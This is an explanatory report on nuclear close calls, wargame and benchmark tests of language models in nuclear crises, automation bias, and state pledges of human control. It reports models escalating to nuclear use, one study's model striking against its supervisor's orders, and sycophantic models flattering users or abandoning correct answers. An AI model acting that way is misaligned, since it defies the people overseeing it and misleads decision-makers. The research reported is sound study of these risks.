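In the first row, a clean record is nearly seven times as likely if the risk is low, so it is useful evidence. In the last row, it is no evidence about the risk, because survivors would always see a clean record. The philosophers Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom called this effect an "anthropic shadow". Other philosophers, including Teruji Thomas, dispute the reasoning and argue that our survival is itself evidence that the risk was low. The argument is also weaker for limited nuclear use. If B-59 had fired its torpedo and the war had stopped there, many people would have survived to record it.

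Selection also affects stories about individuals. Any crisis that came close to nuclear use but ended peacefully must have included someone who held back or something that got in the way. Finding someone like Arkhipov in such a crisis therefore doesn't show that people in his position usually succeed. To estimate how often they do, historians would need to know how many officers faced a similar choice and what each did, including cases where someone else prevented the harm.

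There is also no reliable list of close calls. The Soviet navy kept the B-59 incident secret for more than thirty years, so other incidents may still be unknown. The danger of Able Archer, on the other hand, may be exaggerated. Miles points out that with so few cases, a new understanding of one can change the overall picture.

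## How language models behave in simulated nuclear crises

Researchers can put a language model through the same simulated nuclear crisis hundreds of times, changing one detail at a time. This produces far more data than the human record contains, but all of it is text that models generated in tests.

### Eight invented nations, 2024

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) simulated a world of eight invented nations, all controlled by the same model. On each of 14 simulated days, every nation could send messages and take up to three other actions from a list that ranged from trade talks to a nuclear attack. A separate model then described the consequences. Some simulations started peacefully, and others just after an invasion or a cyberattack.

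GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never used nuclear weapons. GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat did so in 0.1% to 0.2% of their actions. Because the eight nations take hundreds of actions in 14 days, GPT-3.5 averaged about one nuclear action per simulation. The fifth model, GPT-4-Base, had not been trained to follow instructions and avoid harm. About 7% of its actions were nuclear, or some 20 per simulation, and it generated the words "We have it! Let's use it" as justification for one attack.

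All five models built up their armed forces, even in the peaceful scenario. Escalation sometimes jumped by more than half in a single day, and Rivera and colleagues found no pattern that would predict these jumps. However, most increases in escalation between the start and end of a simulation were too small to rule out chance.

Developers have since replaced all five models. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, a 2025 study by Xu and colleagues found similar behaviour in 12 newer models, including GPT-4o and o1. Better reasoning did not prevent this behaviour, and in some cases a model launched a nuclear strike against its supervisor's orders.

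In another 2024 study, Max Lamparth and colleagues gave language models and national-security experts the same crisis between the United States and China. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) describes the models as significantly more aggressive than the experts and very sensitive to how the scenario was framed. Jensen and colleagues say more cautiously that the models "can be" more aggressive, and point out that the players had no nuclear options. Lamparth's study is the fairest available comparison between people and models because both faced the same crisis, but it provides no direct evidence about nuclear use. Rivera and colleagues also say that people tend to be more cautious than the models they tested, but they base this on different wargames.

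### Payne's 21 games

Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three newer models (OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash) play the leaders of two rival nuclear states. They played 329 turns across 21 games. One state had more warheads and better technology, while the other had a much larger army, roughly like the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960.

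On each turn, a model went through three steps:

1. It assessed the situation, its opponent and its own judgement.
2. It forecast the opponent's next move.
3. It announced an intention and then chose an action, which could be different.

Both sides acted at the same time, each choosing from 30 options described in words: eight kinds of concession, a return to the starting positions, 11 kinds of diplomatic, economic or conventional pressure, and ten nuclear moves. The nuclear moves ranged from announcing that nuclear weapons were under consideration to attacking the enemy's capital and population centres.

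| Share of each model's games | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reached "tactical use" or higher | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Reached "strategic threat" or higher | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| Reached all-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |

In 20 of the 21 games (95%), at least one side reached the level that Payne calls tactical nuclear use. That label is too broad, because it covers every option from a single battlefield strike upwards, including two that are worded as threats. Payne mentions three strategic threats that apparently came before anyone had used a nuclear weapon, so one may have been used in slightly fewer than 20 games.

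Three of the 21 games ended in all-out war, but only one did so because a model deliberately chose it. Gemini made that choice in a scenario about fear of a first strike. In the other two games, GPT-5.2 chose a less extreme action, and a rule that simulated accidents turned it into all-out war. Under this rule, any nuclear move had a 5% to 15% chance of becoming one to three steps more severe, and only the side that made the move knew it was an accident. One deliberate choice in 21 games is too little data to estimate the rate precisely. Even if the games were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from 0.1% to 24% per game.

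Nuclear threats and strikes rarely made an opponent back down. Opponents de-escalated after 25% of the 268 nuclear moves, and after only 18% of those at the "tactical use" level or higher. More often they escalated in return. In about 650 choices, no model selected any of the eight concessions. The mildest option the models chose was to return to the starting positions, which they did 45 times.

The scoring probably explains much of this. On each turn, the side that chose the more escalatory option gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two choices, so a side that made a concession usually lost territory. The models did not see the scores attached to the options, but they could see the territory change hands. The rules also ended a game in mutual destruction only if both sides chose all-out war on the same turn. A side could therefore win by launching an all-out attack before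 the other side responded. Real nuclear states keep submarines at sea to prevent that outcome.

The models all played by the same rules, so scoring can't explain why they differed. When GPT-5.2 played against itself in a dispute over alliances, the game lasted 40 turns and neither side went beyond the mildest nuclear move.

GPT-5.2 changed more than the other models when a scenario had a deadline. Without one, it reached the "tactical use" level in one of six games and lost all four of its games against other models. With a deadline, it reached that level in all eight games and won six. Payne concludes that a model may seem restrained in one setting and be dangerous in another, so testers should vary the time pressure.

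Payne's explanation is plausible, but the deadlines came only with certain scenarios, and he acknowledges that he can't fully separate their effects. In one of those scenarios, the models read that the enemy was about to launch and that success required "decisive nuclear action". In another, they read that all options must be considered when the alternative was national annihilation. A model that escalated in these games was therefore partly doing what its briefing suggested.

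### The same question, five times

Two specialists in international relations wrote 151 scenarios for the Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark of August 2026, which has no opponent and no score. Of these scenarios, 76 concern escalation in a crisis. In one of them, an enemy's conventional strikes have destroyed half of a state's nuclear arsenal, and the model must recommend no escalation, a threat or use of conventional force, or a threat or use of nuclear force.

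Jensen and colleagues varied the countries and some of the wording in the scenarios to produce 9,514 prompts. They gave each prompt to each of eight models five times, with the options in random order, and collected about 380,000 responses. The models refused to answer only six times, and five of those refusals came from GLM.

| Model | Chose a nuclear threat | Chose nuclear use | Gave the same answer all five times | Mixed nuclear and non-nuclear answers |
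|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE 4.5 | 7.7% | 0.7% | 49% | 17% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 9.0% | 0.7% | 36% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9.9% | 0% | 47% | 17% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.3% | 1.9% | 72% | 13% |
| GPT-5.2 | 15.1% | under 0.01% | 47% | 21% |
| Qwen3 | 14.6% | 0.9% | 37% | 27% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 19.6% | 0.8% | 25% | 42% |
| GLM-4.7 | 21.9% | 1.0% | 31% | 34% |

The first two columns of figures are shares of answers in the escalation scenarios, and the last two are shares of prompts. Nuclear threats and nuclear use together made up between 8% and 23% of each model's answers. Random choice would have produced 40%, since they were two of the five options. All eight models therefore tended to avoid nuclear options, and they almost never chose nuclear use.

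Across all the models, the five answers agreed on only 43% of the escalation prompts. This is less erratic than it sounds, because even a fairly steady model will seldom give five identical answers in a row. If it gives its usual answer with probability m each time, then:

**Chance of giving the usual answer five times ≈ m⁵**

With m at 85%, the result is 44%. More importantly, on 24% of prompts, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. On 11%, its answers included both a nuclear option and no escalation at all. DeepSeek gave 78% of its nuclear answers to prompts that it also gave a non-nuclear answer to.

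Jensen and colleagues used a setting that lets a model vary its wording at random. Less randomness would probably make the answers more consistent, but it wouldn't make them better. Gemini was the most consistent model in the escalation scenarios and also chose to use nuclear weapons most often.

### The acting state and the framing

Changing which country the model advised had a large effect. The table gives the average share of nuclear answers across all eight models.

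| Country advised | Nuclear threat or use |
|---|---|
| North Korea | 31% |
| Pakistan | 20% |
| Russia | 17% |
| France | 17% |
| United Kingdom | 14% |
| China | 12% |
| India | 11% |
| Israel | 11% |
| United States | 10% |

GLM's rate of choosing nuclear options varied the most, from 10% for Israel to 55% for North Korea. Every model except Claude chose nuclear options most often for North Korea, while Claude chose them most often for Pakistan.

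Some of these differences may be reasonable. Pakistan threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack, so advice that fits its policy would include more nuclear threats. In a smaller follow-up test, a quarter of the responses that advised China mentioned its policy of not using nuclear weapons first. Jensen and colleagues don't call the pattern a bias because there is no neutral rate to compare it with. But the models may have learned a caricature of North Korea from the news, and the benchmark can't distinguish a caricature from knowledge of a country's policy.

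Framing had a smaller effect. In some prompts, Jensen and colleagues added one sentence saying the state's survival was at risk and another raising the possibility of a strategic nuclear strike. This increased the share of nuclear answers by about eight percentage points for DeepSeek and four each for GPT-5.2 and GLM. The other five models showed no significant change. When the second sentence mentioned a tactical strike instead, only DeepSeek's answers changed significantly, by about five points. No prompt contained the sentence about survival alone, so it is unclear which sentence had the effect.

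A model's answers about crises also did not reliably predict its answers on other nuclear questions. Claude was among the least forceful models in the escalation scenarios but rejected arms-control agreements more often than five of the other seven. All eight models almost always advised states against building nuclear weapons.

### GPT-5.2 in both tests

GPT-5.2 is the only model tested in both Payne's games and the benchmark. It chose nuclear use in fewer than one in 10,000 answers to the benchmark's escalation questions, yet it reached Payne's "tactical use" level in nine of its 14 games. In at least four of those games, it chose a nuclear strike rather than only a threat.

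The most likely explanation for the gap is the set-up of the games, which had an opponent that fought back, rules that rewarded escalation and, in many cases, a deadline. Counting games instead of single decisions explains almost none of it. Small risks do add up over many turns, and a model that chooses nuclear use 1% of the time has an 18% chance of doing so at least once in 20 independent turns. But at the rate GPT-5.2 showed in the benchmark, the chance over 20 turns would be below 0.2%.

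GPT-5.2 would look very safe judged by the benchmark alone and reckless judged by the deadline games alone, so neither result is a general measure of how readily it recommends nuclear use.

### Objections to the tests

The benchmark can't show that any model is too aggressive, because nobody knows the right answers. A nuclear threat might be wise in some of the scenarios, and Jensen and colleagues did not ask human experts to answer the same questions. The benchmark can still show that a model is unreliable if the model recommends both "do nothing" and "threaten nuclear war" in the same situation, since the two are unlikely to be equally good advice.

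Multiple choice may also force a model into an answer it would not otherwise give. Jensen and colleagues tested this by repeating a small sample of the prompts with "none of the above" as an extra option. The models chose it in 12 of 64 escalation responses and more often on other subjects, where many responses attached conditions to an arms-control agreement. Most of the 40 alternatives they gave combined listed options or added conditions to them. Only one included a nuclear element, so the fixed options do not seem to have hidden many nuclear recommendations.

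The models may also have been only playing a part. Payne described one of his leaders as unpredictable and fond of dramatic gestures, and a model trained on books about the Cold War would know how to imitate such a person. He replies that each model played both leaders and kept its own style in either role. This suggests that the role did not determine everything, but all the models may still have behaved more dramatically than they would have as staff assistants. Rivera and colleagues did not tell their models that they were in a simulation, though the country names Red and Purple may have revealed it.

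Sensitivity to wording is a serious problem for ranking models by how hawkish they are. Jensen and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Touchent in which some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English. This sensitivity would also affect real users, because a staff officer who asked a model a question would not know how it would have answered a differently worded one.

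The lack of real stakes in a simulation matters less for models than for human players, because a model receives text in both a simulation and a real crisis. But the text in a real crisis would be much longer and messier, with contradictory reports and details that no test designer had thought of. Nobody has shown that models respond to such text in the same way as they do to the text in a simulation.

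Critics can object that no government plans to let a language model decide on nuclear war, and Payne agrees. Jensen and colleagues find that seven of the nine nuclear states have said in some form that people will stay in control, including Russia, which Schwartz and Horowitz considered uncommitted. The objection is a good reason not to treat Payne's games as a forecast, but it does not apply to less dramatic uses. Rivera and colleagues cite a Bloomberg report that the Pentagon was testing five language models for military planning as early as July 2023.

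### Drafting assessments and options

Payne's games give some evidence of how well models assess an opponent, because each model had to forecast its opponent's next move. Claude's forecasts were close to the actual move 66% of the time, compared with 59% for GPT-5.2 and 51% for Gemini. The dangerous errors were the large underestimates, such as predicting a nuclear test when the opponent was about to carry out a nuclear strike. Errors at least that large made up 6% of Claude's forecasts, 8% of Gemini's and 11% of GPT-5.2's. No person made forecasts in the same games, so we can't tell whether an intelligence analyst would have done better.

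In one game, Gemini wrote that GPT-5.2's habit of making empty threats might be hiding preparations for a real strike, but it forecast only another threat. GPT-5.2 chose a final nuclear warning, and the game's accident rule turned this into all-out war. A commander who received only Gemini's forecast would have missed the doubt in its reasoning, so a staff that uses such a tool should pass on its doubts along with its forecast.

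The benchmark is more relevant than the games to drafting options, because models had to recommend an option from a short list, which is close to what a planning staff does. On about a quarter of the escalation prompts, whether a model recommended a nuclear option depended partly on chance. A staff officer who asked once would not see this variation. Asking several times, with the options in a different order each time, would reveal it with little extra effort. Even if the answers all matched, they would not be independent opinions, because they came from the same model.

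The choice of model would also influence the draft. Jensen and colleagues compared eight models in pairs, and in 27 of the 28 pairs the pattern of answers in the escalation scenarios differed significantly. An office that bought GLM would receive nuclear recommendations more than twice as often as one that bought ERNIE.

Officers who use a model to think through an enemy's options might overestimate the chance of a North Korean threat if the model suggests nuclear threats three times as often for North Korea as for the United States. This is an inference, because the benchmark asked the models to advise each country, not to predict what it would do.

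Jensen and colleagues worry that tools that suggest nuclear threats so readily could make such threats seem normal. That risk depends on how often human planners would list a nuclear threat as an option in the same situations, which nobody has measured. The tests used general-purpose models with a short instruction. A system in service would have its own instructions, documents and software tools, any of which could change its answers, so its users would have to test that exact system and retest it after every update.

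## Reliance on machine advice and the meaning of human control

A language model's effect on a decision depends on how people use its advice, however well staff have tested the model. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output over other evidence, or to stop looking for other evidence. The opposite mistake is unwarranted distrust, which means rejecting advice that is better than one's own judgement. Saltini and Pan (2024), in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, warn that both can distort nuclear decisions even when the AI works as intended.

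### Too much trust and too little

In 1999 the psychologist Linda Skitka and two colleagues had students watch gauges in a simulated flight task, some with an automated aid that was usually right. Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to report, while students without one missed 3%. When the aid wrongly prompted students to act, they followed the prompt 65% of the time, although the gauges contradicted it.

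Experience only partly protects people from following wrong machine advice. In a 2023 study led by Thomas Dratsch, 27 radiologists rated mammograms after seeing a suggestion that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%. Presidents lack the kind of experience radiologists gain from reading scans every day, because none has ever had to judge a real nuclear attack.

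People can just as easily come to distrust machine advice. Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues found in 2015 that people who had watched an algorithm make forecasts were less willing to use it than people who had not, even when they had seen it outperform a human forecaster. They forgave the human's mistakes more readily than the algorithm's.

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn studied both excessive reliance on AI advice and aversion to it in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants judged whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile, and could then change their answer after receiving advice from a human analyst or an AI aid. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among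 those who knew most. The difficulty of the task, participants' confidence in themselves and the description of the aid's competence also affected their answers.

The sample is large, but the participants were ordinary adults with nothing at stake, and Horowitz and Kahn could not randomly assign how much experience of AI each person had. If the pattern holds in armed forces, a short introductory course might leave officers with the level of experience at which people trust AI most.

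A simple formula shows how the two errors combine. Let m be the chance that the machine is wrong, c the chance that the officer catches the error, and r the chance that the officer rejects a correct output.

**Chance that officer and machine together are wrong = m × (1 − c) + (1 − m) × r**

The table assumes a machine that is wrong 1% of the time when it works alone.

| Officer | Catches machine errors | Rejects correct outputs | Final answer wrong |
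|---|---|---|---|
| Well calibrated | 50% | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| Too trusting | 10% | 0.1% | 1.0% |
| Too suspicious | 50% | 1% | 1.5% |

The trusting officer adds almost nothing, and the suspicious one makes the result worse than the machine's alone. But the formula counts all errors equally, and in missile warning some errors are worse than others. A country that rejects a real warning might lose its silo-based missiles, while one that accepts a false warning might start a nuclear war. A country with missile submarines at sea could still retaliate after losing its silos, so it can accept some suspicion of the machine's warnings.

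### Patriot in 2003 and the Vincennes in 1988

During the invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen. On 23 March 2003 a battery's computer classified a returning British Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide, and fired. The British inquiry found that the computer's criteria for such missiles were far too broad and that the Tornado's identification signal had probably failed. The battery crew's training had focused on recognising generic threats and covered little about spotting false alarms.

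On 2 April a Patriot missile killed the pilot of a US Navy Hornet. According to Paul Scharre's book *Army of None* (2018), the operators' screens showed a ballistic missile that did not exist, probably because nearby radars had interfered with each other. A commander ordered the launchers to a ready state without realising that the system was set to fire automatically, and it fired as soon as they were ready.

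The Defense Science Board later found that operators of the Patriot, a largely automatic missile defense system, had learned to trust its software. The system was designed for heavy missile attacks, but in Iraq it engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. With more than 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile, the system was likely to hit a friendly aircraft even if it rarely misclassified one.

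The crew of the American cruiser USS Vincennes made a different mistake on 3 July 1988, when they shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an airliner with 290 people aboard, while fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf. The ship's Aegis combat system correctly tracked the aircraft and recorded a steady climb, but crew members told the captain that it was descending towards the ship. One had also reported a military identification code, probably because his equipment was still pointed at the departure airport, where it could pick up a warplane on the ground. The captain decided to fire less than four minutes after learning of the possible threat.

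The Navy's investigators blamed stress and said that men who expected an attack had unconsciously distorted the data. The display made this easier because it did not show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, so operators had to compare successive altitude figures in their heads. Later analysts suggested another cause: the system had changed the airliner's track number and given the old one to a distant aircraft that really was descending, so anyone who looked up the old number would have seen the wrong aircraft's data.

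| | Tornado, 2003 | Vincennes, 1988 |
|---|---|---|
| Machine's data or classification | Wrong | Right about the climb |
| Human error | Accepted the classification | Misread or misreported the data |
| What might have helped | Narrower criteria, practice with false alarms and more time | A clear display of the climb and someone assigned to look for contrary evidence |

A person approved the firing in both cases. Trusting the machine more might have saved the airliner, and trusting it less might have saved the Tornado, so a general instruction about how much to trust computers would have helped neither crew much.

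### Influence without launch authority

An AI component can influence a launch decision even if it cannot launch weapons itself. Suppose the United States and Russia are fighting a conventional war, and the President asks whether Russia is preparing a nuclear strike. The staff has 200 intelligence reports, of which 20 describe unusual activity at missile bases and the rest describe nothing unusual.

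Software selects the data before the President sees it. If 20 of 200 reports contain warning signs of a nuclear strike, and the software looks for the ten most relevant to a strike, all ten may come from those 20. Every report could be accurate, yet the President would see only warning signs, although 180 reports contained none. The KGB's reporting system had a similar fault without machine learning, because its stations had to send Moscow alarming information.

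The software then ranks the options. *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (Kimball, 2026) describes leaders receiving a menu of strikes that algorithms have adapted to the situation. The Arms Control Association, which Kimball directs, warns that such menus may neglect creative solutions. A president with ten minutes will probably choose from the top of the list. If the list omits telephoning Moscow, it may not occur to anyone to call, even though nobody decided against it. In tests, language models have sometimes recommended a nuclear option in one run and a non-nuclear one in the next, so the ranking might also depend partly on chance.

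Next, a language model may agree with whoever is asking. Researchers call this sycophancy, and several measured it in 2025:

- Aaron Fanous and colleagues challenged three models' answers to mathematical and medical questions. The models gave way in 58% of cases. Most of these changes were from a wrong answer to a right one, but in 15% of all cases a model abandoned a right answer for a wrong one.
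- In *BrokenMath*, Ivo Petrov and colleagues asked models to prove theorems that were subtly false. GPT-5, the best model they tested, went along with the false claim 29% of the time.
- Myra Cheng and colleagues found that 11 models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. In experiments with 1,604 participants, people rated flattering answers as better and trusted them more.

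Developers have since released newer models, which may flatter less, and none of these tests involved intelligence analysis. Cheng's result is still worrying, because users who prefer flattery give developers a reason to keep it. In the example, an aide might type in the President's suspicion that Russia is about to strike and receive a well-written argument that the suspicion is correct. The President would then hear that the AI's assessment agrees with his own view, although the assessment depended on that view.

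Fast answers can shorten the time people spend thinking. When an assessment takes an hour, someone may telephone an ally or notice a mistake while waiting. If it takes ten seconds, the staff has to deliberately set aside time for this. Williams, in her article for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, adds that AI could speed up events so much that people have to rely on it to keep up.

The President gives the order himself in this example, so a promise to keep a human in the loop would not necessarily prevent any of it. There is no public evidence that this sequence has happened in nuclear command, and the nearest evidence comes from conventional war. Agahi cites the American strike on a school in Minab, Iran, in February 2026, which killed more than 150 people, as an example of the danger of relying on AI-generated assessments without verifying the intelligence behind them. Kimball quotes STRATCOM's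 commander, who told Congress in March 2026 that AI was "now integral" to his command's mission. The commander was referring to data analysis in general, which is the stage at which selection would begin.

### Whether AI would give leaders more time

Pranay Vaddi, a former White House arms control official, told ChinaTalk that faster detection and analysis could give a president more time to decide, and that even a few extra minutes would matter. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, also raises this possibility. Critics expect AI to leave less time, and Shanahan thinks the danger of much faster nuclear decisions probably outweighs AI's benefits.

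The two sides are partly describing different situations. In an ICBM attack, the missiles' flight time sets the deadline. Suppose the President has roughly 23 minutes to decide, and assessing the attack, gathering the conference and giving the briefing take 12 of them. If software cuts those 12 minutes to six, the President has 17 minutes to think instead of 11, and the enemy cannot take the gain away. But the staff could waste it by preparing more options or pressing for an early answer.

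A slower crisis has no fixed deadline, so the time each side has to decide depends on how quickly the other could act. If AI cuts the time needed to plan a strike from a day to an hour on both sides, each must assume that an attack could come within an hour. Neither side gains time to think, even though both staffs work much faster.

Neighbouring states have the least to gain from AI meant to give leaders more time to decide. Su and colleagues cite an adviser to Pakistan's prime minister, who said that during the fighting of May 2025 Pakistan had 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether an Indian BrahMos missile carried a nuclear warhead. No software could make that long enough for reflection. Su and colleagues think such a short window gives Pakistan an incentive to use more AI to respond faster, which would leave people even less to do.

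The argument that AI could provide extra time is therefore strongest for long-range missile attacks and for countries that would use that time to check the warning, but it is weak as a general claim.

### Who has pledged human control

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have endorsed human control in some form. Most of the wording below comes from the Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, last reviewed in July 2026. It lists no pledge by Israel or North Korea.

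| State | Pledge | What it leaves undefined |
|---|---|---|
| United States | A human "in the loop" for informing and executing the President's decisions (2022, repeated in May 2026) | Whether approving an AI-written summary is enough |
| France | Human control and involvement in all actions critical to informing and executing decisions (2022) | Which actions are critical |
| United Kingdom | The same joint text as France, plus "human political control" whatever the use of AI (2022) | How much of the advice may come from AI |
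| China | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons (2024) and human responsibility for weapons (2025) | Whether AI may recommend a decision |
| Russia | A "decisive role" for human involvement and judgement (2026) | What software may do in the remaining role |
| India | Human control over nuclear decisions (February 2026) | What may inform those decisions |
| Pakistan | Support for "meaningful human control" over decisions on use | What makes control meaningful |

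The British and French commitment comes from a paper the two countries submitted jointly with the United States in 2022. Shanahan points out that it does not mention AI. An early draft of a later American declaration on military AI contained similar wording, but the published version does not mention nuclear weapons. Su and colleagues explain that officials from states without nuclear weapons feared the wording might make human decisions to use nuclear weapons seem legitimate.

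Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in November 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Vaddi would not call this an agreement, because the two governments had only published the same sentence in their accounts of a meeting. The statement is narrower than the American pledge, since it does not cover the information used to make the decision. It also does not define control or provide a way to check whether either side complies.

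American law on AI in nuclear command is weaker than it sounds. Section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025 makes it policy that AI "should not compromise" the principle of positive human action in carrying out the President's decisions. That sentence concerns what happens after the President has decided, so it does not limit the software that prepares his briefing. It also does not ban any use of AI or define a positive action.

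The United States also applies two standards. It affirms human control over nuclear decisions but prefers "human judgement" for the use of conventional weapons (SIPRI 2026). Su and colleagues call human judgement a lower bar. The distinction is hard to maintain in a crisis, because an assessment produced for conventional forces may reach the President's nuclear conference.

The UN General Assembly's resolution *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) goes further than the pledges. It demands human control and oversight over whole nuclear command systems, including those that contain AI, and urges nuclear states to publish policies that put this into practice. The resolution is not binding and does not define control or oversight. The Assembly adopted it on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly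 Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025).

No nuclear-armed state voted for the resolution. France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States voted against it, while China, India and Pakistan abstained. According to RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, the three Western powers objected that the text left out AI's potential benefits, and Russia wanted the nuclear states to discuss the matter among themselves first. The votes suggest that governments are more comfortable endorsing human control as a principle than taking questions about it from outsiders, though they do not show that the pledges were insincere. On the same day, a broader resolution on military AI passed by 167 votes to 5, with the United States, Russia, Israel and North Korea among those against.

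The Assembly put AI in nuclear command back on its agenda for 2026. In October, India told the Assembly that humans should decide whether to use nuclear weapons, according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026). It did not say what software might do before that decision.

The European Leadership Network, a security think tank, proposes a more useful minimum, which is that leaders must know when AI has generated an assessment, be able to challenge its assumptions, and have the authority and time to disregard it. The crew that shot down the Tornado knew that a computer had classified it and had the authority to hold fire. But they had only a minute and little means of challenging the classification, so they would have failed this test even though they met an ordinary definition of a human in the loop.

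### What the remedies would fix

Each of the main remedies addresses some human failures and some AI failures:

| Remedy | Human failures it would reduce | AI failures it would reduce | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fail-safe review | Skipped checks, unclear procedures, gaps against insiders | Poor testing, tampering, hidden connections | Faults that appear after the review |
| Training with faulty advice | Automation bias and, with enough correct advice, distrust | None directly; people catch more errors | Errors that look exactly like correct output |
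| Raw data beside AI output | Blind acceptance of a summary | Misclassification, biased selection | Corrupted data, and people too rushed to look |
| Ending launch under attack | Haste, misread warnings | False or tampered warnings | Reckless first strikes, bad advice in slow crises |

A fail-safe review is a comprehensive, independent check of how nuclear systems might allow accidental, inadvertent or unauthorised use. Su and colleagues think any future review like the 2022 American one should cover failures of AI models. Williams argues that such reviews can no longer assume that systems behave largely as designed or that engineers can adequately test them.

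Reviewers could judge a system against a numerical limit. Saltini and Pan suggest keeping the risk of an accidental launch below one in 10 million a year and tracing each way a false threat might get past the safeguards. If an AI component reports a nonexistent threat once in ten years, and backup systems and officers each fail to catch the error one time in 100, a false threat reaches the leader once in 100,000 years on average. To stay within the limit, the leader would have to reject it 99 times out of 100, after everyone else had accepted it. This calculation assumes that the checks fail independently, which they probably don't, but it is still useful because it treats human control as a safeguard with its own failure rate.

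Training with faulty advice has some experimental support. In 2008 Elin Bahner and colleagues gave 24 people an automated aid for diagnosing faults in a simulated process plant. Those who had seen the aid fail during training checked its later advice more thoroughly, though they still did not check everything. The study was small, but this kind of training is inexpensive. Instructors would have to mix in plenty of correct advice, or they might teach officers to reject all of it. Presidents would need the training too, but they have little time for exercises.

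Showing raw data would help most when the AI and the sensors disagree, as the sensors and the displays did in June 1980. Staff would also need to see the reports the software left out, because a president can't tell from the reports on the screen that others are missing. Shanahan wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options, so leaders would at least know when to ask for the originals. Raw data isn't enough on its own, because the crew of the Vincennes had correct data and misread it. A plain statement such as "climbing for the past three minutes" would have helped them more than another column of figures.

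Kimball also proposes physically separating AI warning software from launch authority and banning AI from selecting nuclear targets. Separation would stop a software fault from launching a missile directly, but a false warning could still lead a president to order a launch. A ban on target selection would keep AI from choosing the strike options, but not from choosing which intelligence reports to present.

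Ending launch under attack would do the most to reduce the danger from false warnings, because it works whatever caused them. A president who planned to wait for confirmed detonations would not have to decide within 23 minutes whether to trust a satellite, a classifier or a frightened officer. Kimball recommends moving away from prompt retaliation partly for this reason. The drawback is that a real attack might destroy silo-based missiles before they could be launched, and supporters of launch under attack fear that this would make an attack more tempting. Submarines at sea reduce that risk for the United States, but the risk would be greater for a country whose forces are mostly on land. Such a country would also have to protect its leaders and communications well enough that someone could still order retaliation after the first explosions.
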